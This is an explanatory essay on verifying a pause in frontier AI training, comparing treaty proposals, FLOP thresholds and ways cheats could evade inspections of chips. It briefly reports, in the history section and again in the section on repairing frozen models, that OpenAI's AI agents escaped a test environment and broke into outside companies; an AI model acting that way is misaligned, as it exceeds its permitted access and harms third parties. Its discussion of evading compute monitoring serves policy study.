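# Permitted workloads for AI chips held in monitored facilities during a training pause

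## What a training pause would restrict and what AI chips do

A training pause is an agreed halt to training runs above a set size or capability. Training sets or changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Companies train models on AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors built for the large matrix calculations of AI. These chips would still exist during a pause. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, a figure from the research group Epoch AI.

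The chips used for training also run finished models to produce outputs, which is called inference and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They can also simulate physics, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that they often do other heavy scientific computing, such as climate modelling. A ban on training therefore leaves open what owners may do with their chips and how anyone else could tell whether they are following the ban.

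Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which would send inspectors into data centres. One of the seven, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It would require all but small groups of chips to be gathered into monitored facilities, which are declared data centres where inspectors count the chips and check their use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the usual rule, which allows inference on existing models but prohibits large-scale training. Whether inspectors can enforce that rule depends on what the chips physically do during inference and training.

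### One training step and one request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text by repeating one step many thousands of times.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers and the model gives a probability for each possible next token. The chips compare these predictions with the real text to measure the error. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first and calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. These values are called gradients. Different chips process different parts of the batch, so their gradients differ, and the chips have to exchange and combine them before updating the weights. Every copy of the model then applies the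 same update, as *Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (2020) describes, and the chips run the next batch through the updated model.

Chips also need to exchange data because large models do not fit on one chip. The weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model with 70 billion weights, take up 140 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs far more memory than the weights alone, because the backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, written by engineers, calculates that a 64-layer model training on four million tokens at a time would have to store about 84 terabytes of these results if it recalculated none of them. Developers therefore spread the job over many chips. The speed of the whole cluster then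 depends on transferring data between chips while they calculate, so that they spend less time waiting, as another chapter, *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, explains.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes in detail the two stages of an inference request. First, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store a working record of it, called the key-value cache. This stage consists of large matrix multiplications, and its speed depends on how fast the chips can calculate. Then the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the weights from memory again, along with the growing cache, so memory speed is now the limit and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

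Inference has no backward pass, no gradients to exchange and no weight update, so serving customers leaves a model's weights unchanged. But reading a prompt is much the same calculation as the forward pass in training, and a model too large for one chip needs fast links between chips even for inference, though Shavit expects it to need far less bandwidth than training does. Finding heavy matrix multiplication or a fast network therefore does not establish a violation.

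### Reinforcement learning does both

Post-training is the further training of a model after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (also called weights), which covers both pre-training and post-training but not changes to the prompt. They would also treat any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, since otherwise a developer could keep improving it.

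Training and inference are harder to separate in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. The current model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch, a checker or another model scores them, and the trainer updates the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The updated model then has to make new attempts.

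One common method scores each attempt against the others on the same problem, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though the chips generated them all. This is part of why the training loop needs so many attempts.

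Generating the attempts is inference, and it takes up much of the time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step. In their own smaller tests, which used shorter answers, the share was 49% to 58%. Generation uses the same software that companies use to serve customers. Generation and weight updates can also run on separate machines, and *ReFlow* (2026), a paper on one such system, notes that developers increasingly run them in parallel this way. Someone who inspected only the generating machines would see inference. The traffic to and from those machines would reveal the training, because attempts and their scores go out to a trainer and new weights come back.

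### Counting operations

The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs 4, because it needs two matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find the gradients of the weights and one to carry the error back to the layer before. That gives a rule of thumb for a model with P weights and D tokens of training text:

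training FLOP ≈ 6 × P × D

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so training Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. These estimates leave out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which becomes significant in very long texts. In reinforcement learning, if the model generates each token once and trains on it once, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 operations. It can still take up most of the running time, because memory speed limits it. Generation could therefore be a much smaller share of a run when measured in FLOP, as a cap might do, than when measured in chip-hours.

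The research group EleutherAI gives a second way to calculate the total, which is to multiply the speed the chips actually achieve by the time they run. This suits an inspector better because it requires no knowledge of the model. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, but chips in training run well below their advertised speed. A reasonable working figure is 40% of the maximum, which How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* uses in its example.

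A facility with 100,000 such chips at 40% utilisation performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and this facility would pass that cap in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. The table gives the time to reach other totals, and the time for a cheat who diverts only one chip in twenty.

| Training total (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | All 100,000 chips | 5,000 of the chips |
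|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Draft treaty's cap on post-training | 42 minutes | 14 hours |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty's cap on new training | 7 hours | 6 days |
| 5 × 10^24 | OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B | 35 hours | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | A run 100 times larger than that | 145 days | 8 years |

Monthly inspections would have four or five chances to catch the largest run in progress. They would usually come long after a run of 10^24 FLOP had ended, and by then the harm may be irreversible because, as Shavit warns, people can copy a finished model's weights without being detected. If the cap is anywhere near 10^24 FLOP, checks on a large facility must therefore catch a run within hours. The right-hand column gives the times for a cheat who has to keep up a show of permitted work and so can divert only some of the chips. This stretches hours into days and puts the largest run out of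 practical reach. Faster chips would shorten all of these times. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored in one place, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

### From a technical proposal to a petition

Shavit's 2023 paper was an early proposal for an inspection system based on this arithmetic. It was modelled on nuclear safeguards. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and inspectors have had to tell the two uses apart since 1970. Shavit proposed three measures. Firmware on each chip would save a snapshot of the weights in its memory at random moments, together with a digital fingerprint that the owner could not alter. The owner would keep a record of each training run, including its data and settings, and inspectors would check that the recorded run produces the weights in the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from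 the factory, so that inspectors could draw a random sample and know that no chips were missing.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor a world stock of ten million chips and catch nine in ten training runs of around 10^25 FLOP within a month of their end. The stock is now about twice that size. Identifying what a chip is doing is a harder problem than inspecting enough chips. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing an unrelated job, and concluded that owners would have to be free to exempt some chips from the logging firmware until someone found one. Inspectors could then verify only the chips that the owner chose to submit, which would give little assurance if the owner were a rival state.

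For the next three years, mostly specialists discussed the subject. MIRI published a long survey of verification methods in November 2024, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the main need is to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. AI companies took up the subject in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause on June 4, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

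*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, followed a week later. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; the developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

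The AI workers who signed the open letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with an outside party able to verify that rivals were slowing too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought its modest wording made so many signatures possible. He also reprinted a critique by Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought the statement played down the danger. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI laws went further and urged the developers, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), to agree on a pacing framework at once.

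*Pacing the Frontier* contains no threshold, inspection scheme or list of permitted uses for AI chips, so a government that took up its request would have to supply all three. Existing proposals take three approaches. The strictest would switch the chips off, because a government with a stock of working chips could break the agreement and train a dangerous model before others had time to respond. A second would let monitored facilities run existing models and do nothing else. The most permissive would also allow small-scale training and scientific computing, under inspection.

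## The case for running existing models and nothing else

In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) says that under the middle course, inspectors would have to establish that the chips do only inference, and only with permitted models. A commenter on the launch of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's long scenario about an international AI deal, held the view in its purest form, wanting "a blanket ban on the creation and deployment of new models" but letting companies keep offering those already in wide use. The commenter thought those existing models probably would not contribute to a loss of human control however people combined them.

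Two detailed plans include inference-only operation but also provide for training. MIRI's draft agreement permits some training, and *AI 2040* would resume training in a second stage.

### Articles V and VII of the draft agreement

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also cover owners much smaller than the large AI companies. Owners would keep their chips, but in places where inspectors can access them.

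Under Article VII, inspectors would continuously verify on site what the chips do. They could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, add devices to the chips, and re-run declared work on their own machines. They could also restrict how the chips operate, for example by capping the speed of the links between them. If too much doubt remains about a cluster, its owner would have to power it off, and inspectors would check that it stays off.

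Scher and colleagues insist on physical access because they distrust remote checks. For instance, an owner could defeat a check that depends on new firmware by not installing it. They hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later make finer distinctions between workloads possible, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

Under the draft, monitors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The draft permits training runs below set thresholds as well as inference, and inspectors would have to check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. It focuses on training on the grounds that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures".

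That reasoning holds only until models become too capable. Scher and colleagues say the halt must come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or one that can do much of AI research by itself. After that, governments would have to control inference too. If companies are as close to automating AI research as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* feared, the case for letting every existing model keep running is already weakening for the strongest ones.

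### Inference first, training later

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which they delay until 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, companies scale up their models quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when the models are at the level of a human genius, to give alignment research time. The summary also says that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

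Lui reports that the plan's verification scheme would focus first on inference-only checks and then on verified training. The inference-only stage can only be short, since companies in the scenario are training larger models again by the early 2030s.

In that stage, chips could run only approved weights with approved code. Technicians would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips during training and cap the speed of the remaining connections. Inspectors would record the traffic in and out of each rack and re-run a sample of it. They would also wipe the chips' memory at intervals so that no half-trained model would survive, and the operator could then reload approved weights from a protected store. The wiping needs work. In an early test, engineers took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and seem to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

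The main reason for this order is that training seems harder to verify. Lui, who warns against relying on inference checks alone, still calls training verification "arguably more technically demanding". Inference-only equipment might also fit into existing data centres. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note on devices that copy network traffic for inspectors, recommends starting with a demonstration of such a retrofit. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, he wants technical people to build "inference-only retrofit kits". Another summary of the interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives his cost estimate as single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre.

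Sources disagree on how soon this could work. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that governments can verify, today or in the near future, how computing is divided between training and inference. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checks on data centres would take a few years of serious effort. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blog review, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty signed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, and verification is "what would let data centers turn back on". Article VII would have the same effect, because it requires owners to power off chips whose use nobody can verify. An inference-only pause in 2027 would probably begin with most of the chips off.

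Besides letting progress resume, the second stage would help keep open projects ahead of covert ones. Under the plan, inspectors would track 98.5% of the world's chips, which would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million untracked. If each is counted as one H100 at 40% utilisation, together they could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. No single violator is likely to hold them all, and Kokotajlo expects a covert project on smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones. But if the permitted models stay frozen, a covert project with a small share of the chips would overtake them given enough time. This is a serious weakness in a permanent inference-only rule, and better inspection inside the declared facilities would not fix it.

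### A yes-or-no question

The strongest technical argument for the rule is that it gives inspectors less to decide. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed* includes "This compute is only being used for inference and not training" among the claims it aims to make provable. Amodo works on the equipment for this, so it has an interest in the matter. To test the claim, an inspector takes a recorded output and checks whether an approved model produces it from the recorded input. If it does not, the inspector knows something is wrong without having to work out what the chips were really doing.

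Allowing some training requires more judgement from inspectors. They have to work out how many FLOP a run has used, whether several small runs are really parts of one large one, and whether the methods are on the approved list. A run that is legal when inspected can also become illegal later by passing the cap. Physical limits are harder to apply too. A facility that only serves customers can perhaps manage without the fast links that training normally needs, but a facility with permission to train has a good reason to keep them.

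A ban also differs from a limit on the share of computing used for training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such coarse totals reveal little about whether a party is complying. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how precisely a share must be measured. They want AI companies to account for all their computing and spend less of it on making models more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and they think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat.

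An audit that missed 6% of a company's compute would be accurate enough for a slowdown, since a company that reported spending 20% on training and really spent 26% would still have cut back a great deal. The same error would be too large for a ban. If auditors missed 6% of a facility with 100,000 H100s, those 6,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about five days. Under an inference-only rule, auditors would therefore have a simpler question to answer, whether any training is happening, but they would have to answer it much more reliably.

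Reinforcement learning also complicates the question, because it relies heavily on inference. A list of approved models would stop the generating machines from loading new weights after each round, but someone could still have an approved model write millions of worked solutions and train another model on them elsewhere. Those solutions would pass inspection because they would be genuine outputs of an approved model.

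### What governments would get for joining

Under an inference-only rule, the public would keep its current AI services, including those that people and companies have built their work around. This would make a pause easier to vote for and maintain. The rule would mainly restrict development. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no limits, two-thirds of its computing goes to making models more capable. Under the rule, such a company would have to find customers for those chips or leave them idle.

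Keeping the chips running also gives governments a reason to join the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that a coalition could attract reluctant countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country with few chips of its own could not easily get that access outside the agreement.

Civilian nuclear power rests on a similar bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* says that a treaty to pause AI would need checks on how countries use their chips, much as nuclear treaties need their own checks.

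An inference-only rule is stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not forbid its members to enrich uranium. A closer parallel is the 2009 agreement between the United Arab Emirates and the United States, under which the Emirates may run reactors but gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Inspectors there do not have to judge whether an enrichment plant is peaceful, because there should not be one. Supporters of inference-only operation want the same simplicity for data centres.

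The comparison with nuclear inspections fails because computing leaves no physical stock to measure. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and an unexplained shortfall is evidence. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and it aims to detect a loss of directly usable material within about a month. A chip used for training last night looks the same this morning as one that served customers, so inspectors need a record made at the time. Taking a month to detect a violation would also be far too slow for training runs that a large facility can finish within hours.

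Unlike the electricity from a reactor, a permitted model may also be able to help with a cyberattack or with designing its own successor. And the nuclear bargain mostly binds countries that do not have the weapon, while an AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, which lead the field and hardly need to be offered access to chips. In return, they would get continued use of their own chips and some assurance about each other. That may be enough, but the success of nuclear safeguards with smaller powers is weak evidence that it would be.

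### Which model is the permitted one?

All of this assumes that inspectors can record exactly what an existing model is and recognize it later. They can do this if the model is a single file. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. Inspectors could compare a model's fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

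A commercial service consists of many files, however. Companies often store the same weights at lower numerical precision to make them cheaper to run, and each version has its own fingerprint even though making it involved no training. The sample records in Dean and Larsen's proposal contain what appear to be a main model, a smaller version of it, a preview of the next model and a classifier that looks for misuse. If the preview counts as existing on the day the pause begins, every developer has a reason to hurry its unfinished models onto the list beforehand. Excluding it would require someone to define when a model is finished.

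Fine-tuning can also leave the main file untouched. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, stores two thin matrices whose product is the change to a matrix of weights. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, the full change contains d × k numbers, while the thin matrices contain r × (d + k), where r is a small number chosen by the developer. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, the thin matrices contain 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million.

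A low-rank adapter for two of the matrices in each of the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B would take up about 66 megabytes, against 140 gigabytes for the model. Over a link capped at 10 megabytes a second, the model would take almost four hours to arrive and the adapter seven seconds. The software could load the adapter alongside an approved model, which would change how the service behaves while the model's fingerprint still matched. A list of approved weights is therefore not enough, and inspectors must also control the code and everything it loads.

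*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a technical design for such inspections, aims, among other things, to let inspectors check that a facility deploys only approved models and approved "scaffolds", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. But approving software creates ongoing work. Re-running a calculation is most useful if it gives exactly the same result, and a critic in the online discussion of the paper points out that any new version of the software can silently break the match. Inspectors would then have to freeze all the software or "commit to revalidating it forever".

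The critic expected the resulting overhead to severely slow most real workloads and drive serious work off monitored hardware. This looks too pessimistic about speed. The developer DeepSeek reports very little loss of speed from making its calculations repeatable, and Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5%. But the critic's point about updates still holds, because data centres need security fixes at short notice. An inspectorate that takes weeks to approve each fix would leave every permitted service open to attack in the meantime.

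### Repairing a frozen model

Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to fix than faults in the software. If a permitted model began breaking into outside companies, as OpenAI's escaped agents did, the operator could rewrite its standing instructions, remove some of its tools, block certain requests or go back to an older model, all without any training. These measures would help, but users can often get round instructions. Scher and colleagues note that people can still fairly easily craft inputs that make leading models produce what their developers tried to prevent. New tricks would keep appearing during a pause. The usual responses are to train the model to resist them or to train a classifier to catch them, and a strict inference-only rule forbids both.

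Further training can take very little computing. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on ten million tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7, or 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the computing used to train Llama 3 70B, and 16 H100s at 40% utilisation could do it in 11 minutes. The draft agreement would allow it, since its cap on post-training is more than 20,000 times higher. Reinforcement learning to correct a fault that is hard to fix would need more computing, but probably still a small fraction of what the original training used.

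Developers could therefore repair models without bringing training back into the large facilities. A developer could train the patch on a small separate cluster, under inspection, and submit the result. If inspectors approved it, they would add its fingerprint to the list, and the main facility would load it like any other permitted model. The chips in the large facilities would remain inference-only, with the fast links still removed.

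It is hard to decide what counts as a repair. The training procedure used to make a model refuse dangerous requests can also make it better at writing code, or remove its existing refusals. A cap on the computing in each patch limits how much one patch can change the model, but a developer who submits one every week makes 52 changes a year. Inspectors would need to keep a running total for each model and test whether the patched version had become more capable as well as safer. A government could avoid these problems for the first few months by refusing every patch, but it could not keep doing so for the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might last. Inspectors would then have to decide again whether a given piece of training is allowed, though for a few dozen chips instead of millions.

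## The case for also allowing limited training and research

Inspectors who can judge a repair can also judge other small training runs, and there is good reason to allow those that could help end the pause. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift a pause once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has a several-year record of solving its problems. Researchers can hardly build that record without training models. To check whether a test catches deceptive models, for example, they may train a small model to deceive and then try the test on it.

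The proposals that allow limited training and research differ in what inspectors would check. MIRI's draft treaty limits the size of each training run. Dean and Larsen would limit how much of a company's computing goes into improving its models. Under whole-lab inspection, a proposal from August 2026, inspectors would work inside the companies and judge what each run is for.

### A limit on each run

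Under Article IV of the draft treaty, the rules for a training run depend on its total FLOP and on whether it trains a new model or further trains an existing one, including one created after the treaty began.

| Size of run (FLOP) | New model | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
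| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

The cap for further training of existing models is ten times lower, which makes sense because that training builds on what the model has already learned. By the 6 × P × D rule, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a new model with one billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a company could train a comparable model with approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be over the limit.

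For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to submit all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. One US and one Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The inspectors could not take data away. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Requiring both inspectors' approval protects each country from the other's dangerous runs, but it also lets either government delay the other's commercial products. Developers would try to keep their runs below 10^22 FLOP to avoid such delays.

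Runs above 10^22 could use only techniques from an approved list. The list would also help expose forbidden research, because if inspectors find an unfamiliar method in the code, somebody must have done the research to invent it. This depends on inspectors knowing the field well enough to notice.

The technical body could also make exemptions, and the draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. An exempt run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and a smaller one could be approved by default. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. An exemption would be easy to grant for a model that only reads X-rays. But a model that reads doctors' notes and answers patients' questions needs general language ability, and at 10^24 FLOP it may also learn many other skills. Inspectors would therefore have to test what an exempt model can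 do, regardless of its intended use.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They instead propose capping FLOP, the number of computing operations in a training run, which inspectors can count in advance. They compare the cap with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Because nobody knows what size of training run is dangerous, they deliberately set the cap low. The technical body's director could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments in the proposed agreement agreed to keep it.

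The draft's limit on unmonitored hardware fits these numbers. Nvidia rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the 16 chips that an owner may keep outside a monitored facility can do about 1.58 × 10^16. At full speed they would reach 10^22 FLOP in

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds,

or a little over a week. They would reach 10^24 in about two years. At the more realistic 40% utilisation, the times are 18 days and five years. Calculating at 8-bit precision would roughly halve them, since the draft counts every operation in full even when the numbers are shorter. The owner of a small cluster could therefore stray into the range that needs approval within weeks, and nobody might notice. Passing the outright ban would take so long that the chips would probably be obsolete first.

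### When small runs add up

The same threshold is far looser inside a large facility. One hundred thousand H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10^22 FLOP in 250 seconds. Article IV limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. The facility could complete a hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP, totalling 10^24 FLOP, in seven hours. It could complete about 126,000 such runs in a year without needing approval for any of them.

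A hundred small models trained separately are not equivalent to one large model, because each learns only from its own share of the data. In a large run, the chips combine their gradients at every step, so each weight benefits from all the data. But a hundred consecutive runs on the same weights amount to a single long run. One run of 10^22 FLOP could train Llama 3 70B on about 24 billion further tokens, and ten such runs would reach the cap for existing models. Inspectors would therefore need to keep a running total of training compute for each model, as they would for repairs. The draft's definition of a training run helps a little because it includes large-scale searches over training settings, so a developer could not easily present such a search as hundreds of unrelated experiments.

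The more serious worry is that small experiments lead to better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued during a pause, then after two years a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today, more than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used. After less than six years, it would match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same pace, from 16 chips to five after one year and to less than a single H100 after three. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

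How much of this progress could come from small runs depends on whether their results hold at larger scale, and some clearly do. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used small test models to forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text. Each test model used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each test model took no more than about 2 × 10^21, well within the range that Article IV does not restrict. OpenAI could not forecast every ability this way, but a company could still use permitted runs to plan a large one and start it on the day the pause ended.

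Finding a better algorithm is harder than predicting how a known one will perform. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, especially the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models.

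This is partly good news for the draft, because it suggests that algorithms for small models improve much more slowly than threefold a year. It also means that a single small test can make an important idea look much less useful than it is. But Gundlach and colleagues discovered the transformer's growing advantage by training both designs at several sizes and comparing the trends. Anyone who can do enough small runs can use the same method, so a cap on size alone would slow the search for better algorithms without stopping it.

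Article VIII of the draft would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify. The methods at issue include new model architectures, training algorithms, ways of choosing or generating data, and ways of splitting a run across chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think it necessary because progress sometimes comes in jumps. By the estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump during a pause might come with little warning. They also fear that someone might find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, which would cause a treaty based on counting chips to fail.

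The draft relies on monitoring researchers to enforce this article, because inspectors cannot enforce it by watching hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. This might work in a large company, where many people would know about a forbidden project, but it would work less well against a small group, such as three colleagues with a promising idea and 16 chips. Safety researchers would make enforcement harder still, since they need the same skills and often run similar experiments. This seems the most likely of the draft's restrictions to be evaded, and the low cap on each run is partly a safeguard in case it is.

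### A limit on the total

If small runs are dangerous because they add up, inspectors could count their total compute instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen) proposes this, although it aims for a slowdown rather than a pause. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the type and number of chips, the time, the person responsible and the code or model involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by purpose, and an outside auditor would check the result. The shares below come from the paper's example, before and after a limit.

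| Use of the company's computing | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The rows add up to 98% and 99%. The rest is computing for customer requests that the company later uses for training. The proposal counts this together with the third row, which brings the capabilities share to 66% and 20%. The company's own use of its models, such as writing code or generating attempts for reinforcement learning, also counts as capabilities research if it serves that purpose.

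The definition of capabilities research covers all work that makes models more capable to any real extent, even if it also makes them safer, because a company could otherwise relabel much of its research as safety work. Under this definition, many useful safety experiments would compete with ordinary product development for the same 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that no crisp definition exists and that there are many edge cases.

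Public reports would make relabelling riskier. Dean and Larsen imagine one every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" row, chosen at random so that a project's chance of selection grows with its computing. If a fraction f of the computing in that row really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project turns up in the sample is

1 − (1 − f)^30.

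A company that mislabels 10% of its projects has a 96% chance of being exposed in a single report. At 2%, the chance is only 45%, but it rises to 91% over four reports if the company keeps cheating at that level. These figures assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is doubtful when the company writes the description.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic logging method would withstand a company determined to cheat. The error of 6 percentage points they hope for depends on stronger auditing, and even then a company that reports exactly 15% could be at 21%, which is 40% more research than it reported. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating pace, by about a year. They say a year is most likely too little and that governments should use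 it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty or the plan in *AI 2040*.

Under this method, a hundred small runs count as much as one large run with the same total compute. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this matters because, if governments delay only the large runs, researchers keep finding better methods that nobody can yet use at full scale. Lifland calls this unused progress a "software overhang". Once large runs resume, companies could apply all of it at once, and models might improve suddenly. Other countries could also steal the methods in the meantime and use them first.

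The same question arises when one company pauses by itself. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes two versions, one that stops only frontier training runs and one that also stops small-scale capabilities research. Irving would let the company choose, so that it can fit the pause to its existing teams. If Lifland is right about the overhang, stopping only frontier runs achieves much less than it seems to. However, while a company can easily show that it has cancelled a large run, outsiders would need something like Dean and Larsen's audits to believe that it had also stopped its small experiments.

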